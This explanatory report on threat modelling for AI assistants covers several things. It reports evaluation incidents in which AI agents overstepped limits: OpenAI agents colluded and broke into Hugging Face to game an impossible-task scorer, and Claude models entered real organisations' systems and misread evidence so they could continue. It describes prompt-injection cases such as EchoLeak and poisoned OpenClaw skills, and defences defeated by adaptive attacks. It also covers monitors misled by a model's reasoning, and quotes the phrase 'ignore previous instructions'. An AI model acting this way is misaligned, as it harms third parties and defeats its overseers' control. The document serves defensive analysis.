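In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models and datasets, during a test of their hacking ability. No person had told them to attack Hugging Face, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The break-in looked like a crime to Hugging Face, which had already contacted the FBI when OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI took about a week to realise this, as Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) also notes.

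OpenAI let outside researchers examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had communicated with one another without permission and about 700 had joined the attack. They were trying to get a passing score. Many had received impossible tasks, so they looked for a way to trick the automated scorer and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Agents joined in even though they recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. METR's figures are approximate because its investigators had so much material that they had to rely heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable.

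On the impossible tasks, OpenAI reports that none of its models had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test before the incident, and that 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another came from those 198. The break-in could not have helped the agents, because they were trying to satisfy a check that they had read about but that OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't make. Some agents refused to take part, and wrote that the attack was unethical.

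The news led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 test runs and describes three cases in which Claude models entered the systems of real organisations. Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. The models had been told to break into a fictional target, wrongly told that there was no internet access, and given no limits on where to look. Anthropic later found a fourth case, and a search of about 481 million transcripts turned up nothing else as serious.

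Anthropic at first mainly blamed the test setup, because the models seemed to have believed their instructions. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers re-ran parts of the transcripts with stronger signs that the targets were real. In the re-runs, Claude Mythos 5 carried on until the evidence was unambiguous. Another model, which had stopped by itself in the original run, continued the attack in most of the re-runs. Anthropic now describes the behaviour as recklessness combined with biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue. It found no sign that any model had a goal beyond the assigned task.

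Correct information about internet access would not necessarily have prevented all this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, where testers deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access and it still took unauthorised actions. CNN in August 2026 and The Indian Express in September reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests. METR found no such cases in an initial scan of its own evaluations.

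The incidents are weaker evidence about ordinary products. In the OpenAI and Anthropic cases, the models had instructions to hack something and ran without the safeguards that customers get. OpenAI found that its models' tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold under ChatGPT's normal instructions and software. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely when nobody has asked Claude to carry out a cyberattack. Both companies have a commercial interest in that conclusion, and Anthropic admits that its tests before release did not reveal misbehaviour this severe. Still, nobody will ask an email assistant to break into a computer, which probably makes this behaviour much less likely.

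### Describing an agent that goes too far

A milder version could happen in an office. A customer asks the email assistant for a copy of a contract that isn't in the files. The assistant finds a supplier's password in an old email and logs in to the supplier's website to look for the contract there. No attacker is involved, and the assistant is doing what the customer asked.

Parts of an attacker model fit well when the threat is the AI assistant itself. Its access is its tools and files, plus any passwords it comes across. Its knowledge is everything it can read, much like an employee's. Its budget is the computing time the company pays for.

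The goal column fits an assistant badly, because an outside attacker wants something the company doesn't want, while the assistant is working towards a result the company would welcome. An entry such as "answer the customer" gives no warning of trouble. The economic test also fails, because the agent doesn't pay its own costs and the threat of prison can't deter it. In OpenAI's case, 700 agents put enormous effort into an attack that could not improve their scores. Anyone who had worked out the actual gain beforehand would have dismissed the attack as unrealistic.

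nccdavid's advice to treat the language model as a potential attacker is still useful for deciding on permissions, since a missing permission stops a hijacked agent and an overeager one alike. But it doesn't help a team predict when an agent will go too far. For that, the threat model needs a description of the task and of what might happen when the agent can't complete it by permitted means.

Impossible tasks played a large part in OpenAI's findings, so the team should list the ways a task could become impossible and give the agent an acceptable way to fail. OpenAI now rewards models in training for asking for clarification or stopping safely. A company that buys a finished model can't change its training this way, but it can limit the time spent on each task and accept "I couldn't find it" as an answer.

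The team should also write down which systems are off limits. Anthropic thinks a clear statement of scope would probably have kept its models off the internet. Its later experiments were less encouraging, because although hints that an attack was unauthorised made Claude Opus 4.7 much less likely to proceed, Claude Mythos 5 needed unmistakable proof that its target was real before it held back. Writing down the limits takes little effort and is worth doing, but software outside the model has to enforce any limit that matters.

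The threat model should also cover other people's property. A company normally lists only its own assets, and that list would have left out every organisation that Claude entered. For the email assistant, the list should include the supplier's website and any other outside system that a stored password could open.

Finally, someone has to notice what the agent is doing and be able to stop it. For its most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The alerts shouldn't depend only on the agent's explanations. When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning, the monitors missed the Claude Mythos 5 case because they treated the targets as simulated based on that reasoning.

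An entry for the email assistant might read: "If the assistant can't find a document, it may use a password from an old email to search a supplier's website. Remove passwords from the mail it can read, block it from outside websites, and have it report the missing document after five minutes. The office manager gets an alert about any blocked attempt and can switch the assistant off."

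## Grading the evidence that a threat is real

Every threat on a team's list needs a note of how good the evidence for it is. MITRE, the US non-profit organisation behind ATLAS, added a field for this to the catalogue in September 2025. MITRE ATLAS calls the field *technique maturity* and defines three levels:

- *Feasible* means that the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- *Demonstrated* means that it has worked on a realistic AI system, in a demonstration or in an exercise where a friendly "red team" plays the attacker.
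- *Realised* means that a threat actor has used it in a real-world incident targeting an AI system.

A hidden instruction counts as a feasible threat if it fools a bare language model in a university's test set-up. It counts as demonstrated if a hired tester uses it to get a file out of a realistic email assistant, and as realised once a fraudster uses it against a company's working assistant.

In 2026 the ATLAS team added a maturity filter to its website's matrix of techniques. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, explain that the filter helps users set priorities between emerging and mature threats. MITRE's data file for May 2026 contains 101 techniques, and EC-Council counts 57 case studies, up from 33 in September 2025. MITRE now publishes updates every month, so a team should record the date it looked up a grade.

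Each grade applies to a technique, and a single incident anywhere is enough for the top grade, "realised". Suppose 10,000 companies use email assistants. If one of them suffers a certain attack in a year, the technique is graded "realised" and the average risk per company is 0.01%. If 500 suffer it, the risk is 5% but the grade is the same.

### Why ATLAS needed the levels

MITRE describes ATLAS as a record of observed attacks and "realistic demonstrations" by red teams and security groups. Readers easily forget that it includes demonstrations. CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* calls the catalogue's contents real-world case studies, but the article's opening example is a 2020 exercise in which Microsoft's red team attacked an internal Microsoft system.

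Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023), in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, had already objected to this loose use of "real-world". They reserved the term for events outside academia that someone intended to be harmful and the affected organisation did not want. They then reviewed eight cases, most from ATLAS.

| Case | What happened | Objections |
|---|---|---|
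| Cylance antivirus | Researchers disguised malware by adding text that the product associated with safe files. | Researchers told the company, and no criminal use was confirmed. |
| Translation service | Researchers trained a copy of a commercial model on its answers. | It was academic work without malice, and copied one language pair from a product with over 100 languages. |
| Face-recognition company | A badly configured server exposed training data and code. | An outsider reported it, and no attack was confirmed. |
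| Patch on a hat | Researchers printed a pattern that stopped software from recognising the wearer. | It was academic work, easier methods exist, and the patch attracts attention. |
| Proofpoint spam filter | Researchers built a copy of the filter and used it to get past the original. | Researchers reported it, and other parts of the detection system still worked. |
| Chinese tax office | Fraudsters passed face checks with stolen photos and deepfakes, and obtained $77 million. | Ordinary identity checks could have prevented much of it. |
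| Bing | Google accused Microsoft of copying its search results. | None. |
| Voice verification | Researchers played a sound that made a system accept the wrong speaker. | It was academic work that needed a known room and a set distance from the microphone. |

Only the tax fraud was plainly a crime with a victim. The Bing case was a dispute between two companies, and, as Raff and colleagues note, the alleged copying did not need machine learning.

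The review can't show what share of ATLAS cases lacked a malicious attacker, because Raff and colleagues added some well-known papers and dropped cases that had no detailed second source. They also dropped attacks that relied only on human effort, such as the one on Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post racist messages. That choice probably made real malice look rarer than it was, since real attackers often rely on human effort. The objection to the tax fraud, that it was preventable, also differs from most of the others because it doesn't cast doubt on whether a real theft took place.

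The maturity field resolves much of the complaint by letting readers hide every technique that nobody has used maliciously. ATLAS data also labels each case study as an incident or an exercise. For example, PromptRiskDB's *AI Security Reference*, on a site that republishes the data, lists a 2019 Brown University project on the language model GPT-2 as an exercise and a 2022 compromise of PyTorch, a popular machine-learning library, as an incident.

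However, the levels don't show whether an attacker would have a reason to use the technique. Researchers could demonstrate the hat on a real security camera, and it would still be a poor disguise because a guard would notice it. Grades can also mislead when a technique is defined broadly. If ATLAS lists the hat and the tax fraud together as ways of fooling a model, the fraud gives both a realised grade. A team therefore has to read the cases behind a grade as well as the grade itself.

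### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act on a user's computer and accounts without constant supervision. In February 2026 MITRE (2026) published a rapid investigation of what it called critical incidents involving OpenClaw. There were four:

- A security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. The researcher could read credentials for connected services and take full control of the container, the closed-off environment in which the agent runs.
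- A researcher published a poisoned *skill*, an add-on that gives an agent new abilities, in a public registry.
- A researcher found that a single click on a malicious link could hand an attacker the user's whole computer. This flaw has the number CVE-2026-25253 in the public list of software vulnerabilities.
- HiddenLayer, a security company, built a web page with hidden instructions that made OpenClaw run a script. The script planted more instructions in the agent's future prompts, so an attacker could keep sending it commands.

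Researchers found or staged all four. The poisoned skill came closest to a real attack, because strangers downloaded it. According to PromptRiskDB's *Supply Chain Compromise via Poisoned ClawdBot Skill*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant, ran the skill and asked the user for permission to contact a web address. The user agreed because the address looked like the registry's own. The skill then contacted the researcher's server and warned the user about the danger. MITRE reports more than 4,000 downloads within an hour, but the researcher used a script to inflate that figure, so it doesn't measure how many people were fooled.

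MITRE nevertheless graded two groups of techniques as realised, those for compromising the AI supply chain and those for stealing data through an agent's tools, and graded the others as demonstrated. These maturity grades reflect what people had done to other systems, and MITRE recommends using maturity "as a proxy for real-world likelihood". The announcement, *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026), goes further. It uses "likeliest" in its title and refers to techniques that adversaries rely on, although none of the four cases involves an adversary.

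Inferring likelihood from maturity is partly sound. If someone has already used a technique maliciously, at least one person thought it worth the trouble, which no laboratory result can establish. That evidence can also reasonably apply to a new product when the attack route is the same. For example, people install OpenClaw skills from a public registry much as programmers install software packages, usually without reading the code. Criminals had poisoned packages for years, and attackers later published malicious OpenClaw skills, as HiddenLayer describes.

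The inference is weaker when the old system and the new one differ. According to PromptRiskDB, ATLAS cites the PyTorch case in its grade for compromised AI software. Somebody uploaded a malicious package under the same name as one that PyTorch needed, and some users' computers installed it automatically. Although the case is good evidence that people attack software registries, no language model read anything, so it isn't evidence that a skill's hidden text can control an agent. The motive is also uncertain. The package copied users' private keys, but BleepingComputer, a technology news site, reported that the person responsible claimed to have been doing security research.

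A grade for one technique can also extend to related techniques. insidejob's *AI Supply Chain Compromise*, another copy of the ATLAS data, shows a single realised grade for a technique with six sub-techniques, including tampering with hardware, data, software and models. MITRE's OpenClaw table likewise puts poisoned skills and a tampered language model under one realised grade, although uploading a skill takes an afternoon and tampering with a major vendor's model would probably require breaking into the vendor.

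A grade of "demonstrated" can also make a threat look less urgent than it is. Anyone who searched the internet for the open control panels could have done what the researcher did, without any clever technique.

MITRE also looked for techniques that recurred across its investigations, to find the ones attackers were most likely to use. But researchers chose the four cases, so the pattern mainly shows what researchers like to test. Recurring techniques may still be good places to put a defence, because blocking one could stop several attacks.

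### Cases that fit none of the levels well

Researchers at Aim Security found EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that searches a company's email and documents. An attacker could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. If the employee later asked a related question, Copilot might retrieve the email, follow the instructions and leak private data in the web address of an image. The employee didn't have to open the email or click on anything.

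Aim reported the flaw privately. Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in 2025 and said that no customers had been affected. Under MITRE's definitions, EchoLeak counts as a demonstration, as does an exercise on a realistic copy of a product. But EchoLeak is much stronger evidence, because it succeeded against a product that companies were already using. Microsoft's fix applies only to this flaw, so somebody may find another way to do the same thing to Copilot or a different assistant.

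Payloads with no known victim are harder to grade. MITRE's definition of realised requires a threat actor to have used a technique in an incident targeting an AI system. It does not require success, so a fraudster's email that the assistant ignored could count. The definition is less helpful for injections on public websites, such as those that Khodayari and colleagues found, because AI agents may never have read many of them. These injections are still evidence that people are trying the method, though calling all of them incidents would stretch the word.

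Agents that overstep their limits don't fit the grades either. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, there was a real victim but no threat actor in the usual sense. A team that looks only at techniques graded as realised could miss this kind of harm.

### What ordinary security can add

MITRE's older catalogue, ATT&CK, covers attacks on conventional computer systems. MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations", so an ATT&CK entry is a sign that somebody has used the technique. The catalogue also links techniques to the groups and malicious software known to use them, so researchers can count how many use each one. *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats* (2026) puts a technique in the most urgent tier if at least ten groups or pieces of software have used it, or six if defenders have few sources of data for detecting it. A technique also qualifies if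 it is linked to a flaw that ransomware gangs have exploited. Other techniques with three to nine known users go into the middle tier. The cut-offs are arbitrary, but they distinguish common attacks from rare ones, which ATLAS's levels can't do.

The same study shows that those counts are hard to transfer to AI. Of the 333 ATT&CK techniques it covers, MITRE had published explicit links to ATLAS for only 33. The researchers matched the rest to ATLAS themselves, by the attacker's general aim.

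ATT&CK now includes more about AI, so it matters whether an entry describes AI as the attacker's tool or as the target. The previous version added techniques called "Query Public AI Services" and "Generate Content", according to Positive Technologies' *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update*. Both describe criminals who use AI as a tool. In October 2026 MITRE added further techniques, some focused on AI and some that AI makes possible, along with an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Such a breach provides little evidence about whether anyone will attack an email assistant.

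CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities includes some in AI software. In May 2025, for example, CISA added a flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI agents. The flaw let attackers run code on a server without logging in, so they did not need prompt injection. The one-click OpenClaw flaw was not in the catalogue when PromptRiskDB compiled its 2026 data.

An AI product's absence from that catalogue is weak evidence that it is safe. CISA lists only flaws with a CVE number, and many weaknesses in AI systems will never get one. For example, if a company lets its assistant read salary records and write to strangers, the resulting weakness wouldn't get a CVE number because no vendor made a mistake.

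The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a numbered flaw within the next 30 days. It is a project of FIRST, an association of security teams. The risk accumulates over longer periods. If a flaw had a 3% chance of being exploited in every 30-day period, and the periods were independent, the chance of exploitation at some point in twelve periods would be 1 − 0.97¹² ≈ 31%. In practice, the score changes as new information arrives. It also refers to exploitation anywhere in the world, so the chance for a particular company is usually much lower.

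As far as anyone knows, most recorded flaws never reach that point. In November 2026, Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded that year by the middle of the month, citing the security firm VulnCheck. Attackers exploit about 1.4% of them, which would be around 1,400. That share has stayed steady while the total has more than doubled, so the number of exploited flaws has probably more than doubled too.

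The 1.4% figure is a good reason not to treat every published flaw as a coming attack, but a team shouldn't apply it directly to techniques such as prompt injection. A vulnerability is one fault in one product, and a patch can remove it. But prompt injection works against many products with changes of wording, so a single attacker can try it on all of them.

### A finer record for each threat

A team can avoid many of these problems by replacing the single grade with four questions. Has anyone with a real motive attempted the attack? Has it succeeded? Did it cause harm? Was the target a system like ours? For the email assistant, which uses a rented model and doesn't browse the web, the record might begin like this:

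| Threat | Attempted? | Succeeded? | Caused harm? | System like ours? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft through an email, as in EchoLeak | No known attempt | Yes, in researchers' tests of the real product | None known | Yes, an assistant that reads company email |
| Hidden instructions on web pages | Yes | At most 8% of the time in researchers' tests | Unknown | Partly, since only the source of the text differs |
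| Poisoned skill | Not in the researcher's case, but later by attackers | Yes, strangers ran the researcher's skill | Not in the researcher's case | No, unless we install add-ons |
| Malicious PyTorch package | Yes, though the motive is disputed | Yes | Private keys left users' computers | No, the vendor runs the model |
| Stolen API key, as at METR | Yes | Yes | The thieves had a working key | Yes, we have one too |

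The PyTorch case ranks above EchoLeak on MITRE's levels, but EchoLeak matters more for this company because the affected product resembles the company's own and an attacker only needs to send an email. The stolen key is the least novel threat in the table, and the evidence for it is among the best.

Under "attempted" and "caused harm", the team should also record who would have noticed an attack. Microsoft runs Copilot on its own servers and can search its records for signs of EchoLeak. OpenClaw often runs on people's own computers, where a theft could go unseen, so "none known" is much less reassuring there.

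Each answer also needs a date and a source that someone has checked. Foundjem and colleagues found 12 real-world attacks in the AI Incident Database that were missing from ATLAS, which suggests that a low grade sometimes reflects a gap in the catalogue. But incident databases also have errors. Foundjem and colleagues analyse one entry about Tek Fog, an app that supposedly took over inactive WhatsApp accounts to spread political messages in India. The news site The Wire broke the story but withdrew it in October 2022 pending a review, because one of the story's authors had worked on other coverage that the site had retracted.

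The last column can change without any news of an attack. If the company lets its assistant open links next spring, its system will resemble the ones the web-page injections targeted, so the team should update that row before switching the feature on.

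## Why laboratory results can mislead about deployed systems

Several entries in the email assistant's evidence record are based on researchers' tests, including the figure of at most 8% for hidden instructions on web pages. These figures are *attack success rates*, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. They depend heavily on how the researchers ran the test. Attacks on Claude Opus 5, for example, succeeded in fewer than 3% of attempts in one coding test and more than 90% in another. A team needs to know how researchers measured a rate before copying it into its record.

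### A checklist for attack papers

| Question | What to look for | For the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| What access did the attacker have? | White-box access, a view of the conversation, knowledge of the tools | A stranger can send email and usually sees nothing else. |
| Did the researchers test the model alone or inside its product? | The filters, permissions and ordinary code around the model | The spam filter may delete the email before the model reads it. |
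| How many queries did the attack need? | Attempts on the target, plus any practice beforehand | A thousand odd emails from one sender would probably attract attention. |
| What counted as success? | A wrong label, a forbidden sentence or a completed action | A model that agrees to forward a file may have no tool for doing so. |
| Which defences were running? | Whether the researchers switched off the product's own safeguards | A rate without safeguards may describe a product nobody can buy. |
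| Would a person have noticed? | What the user sees during and after the attack | An employee may read "I have sent the contract" and raise the alarm. |

*Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) raises similar questions about a 2023 paper on hospital records. The attacker in that paper is a nurse or doctor who wants to open a patient's file without alerting a machine-learning detector, and who makes other requests as cover. The 2023 researchers assumed that this person had white-box access to the detector and knew all or part of the hospital's access log. Eykholt and colleagues ask how a nurse would get access to software that the IT department presumably runs, and how the nurse would hide the many queries needed to study it. An IT employee might manage both, but could probably bypass the detector altogether.

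The attack also worked less well when the attacker knew only part of the log. The success rate for the cover requests fell from 100% to 25%, though the rate for the target file fell only from 77% to 70%. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that even this partial knowledge meant knowing of 24,749 requests in a week, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would know of 140. The figure of 140 is crude, because one patient can generate several requests and staff also see what their colleagues do, but it would have to be more than 100 times too low for the assumption of partial knowledge to be realistic.

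The checklist can also reveal dangers that a paper missed. For *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to machine-learning systems with millions of users. They often found weaknesses in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models. Testing one model alone would not reveal these weaknesses. They also found that attackers seldom succeeded at the first attempt, even when they knew the software and the models thoroughly.

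### The arithmetic of a whole attack

An attack on a deployed system usually has to get through several steps. Here are invented figures for an email that tries to make the assistant send out a private file. Each percentage is the chance that the attack passes that step after passing the earlier ones.

| Step | Chance |
|---|---|
| The hidden instruction reaches the model | 30% |
| The model follows it | 60% |
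| The assistant has a tool that is permitted to do what the instruction asks | 20% |
| The action escapes detection | 50% |

One attempt succeeds with probability 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.018, or 1.8%. Researchers who paste the instruction straight into the model's input and count how often the model follows it measure only the second step. They would report 60%, about 33 times the probability that the whole attack succeeds.

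Over 100 independent attempts, however, the chance of at least one success rises to 1 − (1 − 0.018)¹⁰⁰, or about 84%.

Attempts are "independent" if each has the same 1.8% chance of success whatever happened to the others, which is rarely true. Suppose the 20% in the third row means that one company in five has given its assistant the necessary permission. At the other four companies, every attempt fails. At the fifth, each attempt has a 9% chance, so at least one of 100 attempts will almost certainly succeed. A randomly chosen company then has about a 20% risk from 100 attempts, even though its risk from a single attempt is still 1.8%.

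Detection also breaks the assumption. In the example, 3.6% of attempts reach the last step, and the company catches half of those. If it permanently blocks the attacker after the first catch, the chance of success within 100 attempts falls from 84% to about 49%. However, an attacker who learns from failures will do better than the formula predicts.

VentureBeat describes a test in which attackers tried to hijack Claude Opus 4.6 while it controlled a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. If the attempts had been independent, eight would have been enough to reach that level. In some test cases, the attacks evidently kept failing however often the attacker tried.

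A bluntly worded instruction in an email may be more likely to sway the model but also more likely to be caught by the spam filter. A team that takes the rate of swaying the model from one paper and the rate of evading the filter from another may therefore be combining figures for two different emails.

### Retesting road-sign attacks on real cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published attacks on four recent, commercially available car models from best-selling brands. Each attack uses stickers with a specially computed pattern to hide a road sign from a car's camera. Two of the models could recognise stop signs and three could recognise 25 mph speed-limit signs, which gave five functions to attack.

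The team had no access to the cars' software. It designed the stickers to fool two publicly available vision models and tested whether they would also fool the cars. It ran all 30 combinations of three attacks, two vision models and five functions three times each.

The stickers worked every time in two of the 30 combinations, and in the other 28 the car recognised the sign every time. The overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, whereas the original papers reported an average of 51.6% for attacks on unfamiliar models. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed against every car.

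Part of the gap probably comes from how earlier researchers measured success. They mostly scored separate video frames or short stretches of road, but three of the four cars stored signs in memory after detecting them. When the team showed one of these cars a sign for a second and then hid it for a minute, the car still registered the sign as it drove past the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, the stickers have to work at every moment when the car might detect it. Wang and colleagues rescored earlier attacks on this basis, and the success rates of some fell from 50–90% to 6.6% or less, even with white-box access.

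Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the one car without it also resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on a car that had it. Memory also makes a different attack easier, because an attacker who wants a car to detect a sign that isn't there has to fool it only once.

The retest has its own limits. The cars drove at 5 mph on a rooftop car park in bright sunshine, and the team had to rebuild the attacks because nobody had published the code. Three runs are too few to rule out an attack, since one that works 30% of the time would fail all three about a third of the time. One of the two attacks that always worked in the retest had succeeded only 18.9% of the time in its original paper, so the laboratory figure understated the danger to that car.

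### Why rates for prompt injection vary so widely

There is no equally direct comparison between laboratory and product for prompt injection. Researchers have instead run many tests on commercial models, mostly in mock-ups of real tasks, and the results range from 0% to more than 90%.

In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. In one scenario, participants had to trick an email-sorting assistant into marking an urgent message as read. An attempt generally counted as a success only if the agent carried out the harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but nearly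 half of those did not count because of what it then told the user.

Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound, because participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger. A stranger who sends an email knows much less. But the rates also include beginners' clumsy attempts, which lower them. When the team reran 2,679 attacks that had already beaten at least one model, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro. That figure is a better estimate for a criminal who copies a proven attack.

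Other tests help separate the causes. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, a report on the model's safety tests, includes results for Shade, an automated attacker from the security company Gray Swan. *INFUSE* (2026), a set of standard tests for agents, shows that even how success is judged can affect the results.

| What changed | Lower rate | Higher rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The attacker's training (Claude Opus 5, coding) | 2.68% | 90.93% after longer and more varied training | Anthropic |
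| Safeguards (Claude Opus 5, coding, stronger attacker) | 18.21% with them | 90.93% without them | Anthropic |
| What the percentage counts (Claude Opus 5, coding, weaker attacker) | 2.68% of attempts | 67.5% of scenarios, with 200 attempts at each | Anthropic |
| The judge (average across models) | 15.4% by fixed rules | 19.6% by a language model | *INFUSE* |

An attack's success also depends on the route it takes. In *LivePI* (2026), another set of tests, injections that arrived by email succeeded between 2% and 20% of the time, depending on the model. Even the most resistant model remained vulnerable to injections in group chats and in links to code repositories. The email figures are the relevant ones for the email assistant.

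Ranking models by these rates is risky. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a test in which Gray Swan replayed 85 recorded agent sessions with injections added. Shade had trained against Claude models, so it may have been better at attacking them than at attacking Beam. The report also warns that a model can behave unexpectedly when it takes over a session that another model began.

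Safeguards usually lower the attack success rate, but some lower it much more than others. In tests of Claude Opus 4.5 in a web browser, Anthropic found that its older safeguards cut the rate only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved ones cut it to 1.4%. A threat model that says only "with safeguards" is therefore too vague.

A product can also be easier to attack than its main model. Claude Fable 5.1 has a safety filter that hands requests resembling cyberattacks to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding test with the stronger attacker, 56.87% of attempts succeeded, all of them through Opus 4.8 and none on the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filter may have sent the most dangerous requests to Opus 4.8, so the two groups aren't strictly comparable, but a test of Fable 5.1 alone would have missed the problem.

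Even a measured success rate of zero doesn't rule out successful attacks. After no attack succeeded in 129 test scenarios, a headline in The Decoder suggested that Claude Opus 5 "may have solved" prompt injection in browsers. If those scenarios were a fair sample of what attackers will try, the true rate could still be as high as about 2.3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The 90.93% in coding doesn't contradict the browser result, because it comes from a different task with the safeguards off. Opus 5 again scored zero in a later browser test of 110 scenarios with safeguards on, but Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model, so nobody had adapted them to Opus 5.

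### Defences that fail against adaptive attackers

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks, but a real attacker can study the defence and design a new attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues took this approach against 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They achieved success rates above 90% against most of the defences, although most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero.

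The team ran a program that repeatedly proposed an attack, measured how well it worked, and used the result to propose a better one. The team also held a competition with more than 500 human participants.

| Type of defence | How it works | Attackers' success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | The software marks the text to trust or repeats the user's request | As low as 1% with fixed attacks, above 95% with adaptive ones, for two defences |
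| Extra training | Developers train the model on examples of attacks | From 2% to 96% for one defence |
| Filters | A separate model looks for suspicious text | Above 90% for three filters and 71% for a fourth |
| Secret checks | The software runs a hidden test for signs of manipulation | For one defence, 76% without knowledge of it and 95% with full knowledge |

The human participants collectively broke every scenario in a selection that the automated search also attempted. The automated search broke 69% of them.

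These results are good evidence that the original tests were too weak, but they don't show how often the defences would fail in use. The automated attackers had plenty of computing power, and in the filter tests they could see the filter's suspicion score for each attempt, which the bulk fraudster from the earlier example would not see. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attacks, which may be most of what an ordinary company receives.

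Testing had not improved much by 2026. Baek, Abuadbba and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security*, examined 11 benchmarks and 22 studies of attacks on agents. They found few adaptive tests of defences, and most of the evidence came from agents working alone. Chu found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions or start only when triggered. A defence could therefore get a perfect score without being tested against an attack that plants false bank details in an assistant's memory.

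### The dispute over worst-case research

Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers are unfair to defenders when they give an imaginary attacker generous access, ignore measures such as monitoring, and then expect a defence built into the model to stop almost everything. A real attacker has to study the target first, and the queries used to do this often look different enough from normal use that a company could detect them.

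Zhang (2026) argues in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* that an attack paper needs only one success under favourable conditions, while a defence has to hold across many models and attackers. Zhang counted 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers among the works cited in 16 review articles. The count is weak evidence of bias because it depends on which topics the reviews cover. Zhang also acknowledges the opposing view that researchers may need to do more work on attacks while they are still learning about the threats.

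Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works, not how hard it is to break. Security researchers traditionally assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, so that a defence doesn't get credit for an attacker's ignorance. No experiment can prove a defence secure, and failing to break one proves very little if the attempt was half-hearted.

Both positions are reasonable, but they support different uses of the same number. A worst-case test shows what a capable attacker could achieve, which a developer needs to know before calling a defence secure. A company setting priorities also needs to know what its likely attackers will bother to do.

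Researchers disagree about whether the cost of an attack counts as protection. Nasr and colleagues would give little credit to a defence that a cluster of rented processors could break in 24 hours. Evtimov and colleagues take the older engineering view that perfect security is usually impossible, so the aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth. The cost of those 24 hours matters less if the attacker can reuse the result. In the competition, one attack template needed only small changes to work in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

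How far to discount a worst-case result therefore depends largely on whether an attacker can practise in private and reuse what works. Nobody outside the hospital has a copy of its detector, and every practice query risks exposure, so the team should discount the published success rate heavily. By contrast, an attacker can subscribe to an email assistant sold to thousands of companies, try a thousand hidden instructions on a private account, and send the target only the one that worked. The target's monitoring would record a single email. The team should note beside each laboratory rate whether an attacker could get a similar system to practise on.

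## How attacks in the field are counted and what the counts miss

To fill in the "Attempted?" column of its evidence record, a team needs to know what people have tried outside the laboratory. The two main counts of indirect prompt injection appeared in April 2026 and come from searches of the open web. For most other attacks, the team has to rely on incident databases, security companies' reports and the press.

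### Searching 1.2 billion web addresses

Khodayari and colleagues searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a free public archive of web pages. That half covered 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (a host is roughly one website). Running a language model over that much text would have cost too much, so they searched for fixed phrases. They collected known wordings, such as "ignore previous instructions", from research papers and security blogs, then swapped in other verbs and nouns, which gave them 3,963 phrases.

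The search produced 27,860 matches on 999 hosts. Many came from tutorials, program code or news articles about prompt injection, so two reviewers separated real instructions to a machine from quoted ones. They grouped matches with similar wording and positions, labelled whole groups where they could, and looked at the rest one by one. They confirmed 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages and 285 hosts. Without this review, the study would have reported more than twice as many injections and three and a half times as many hosts.

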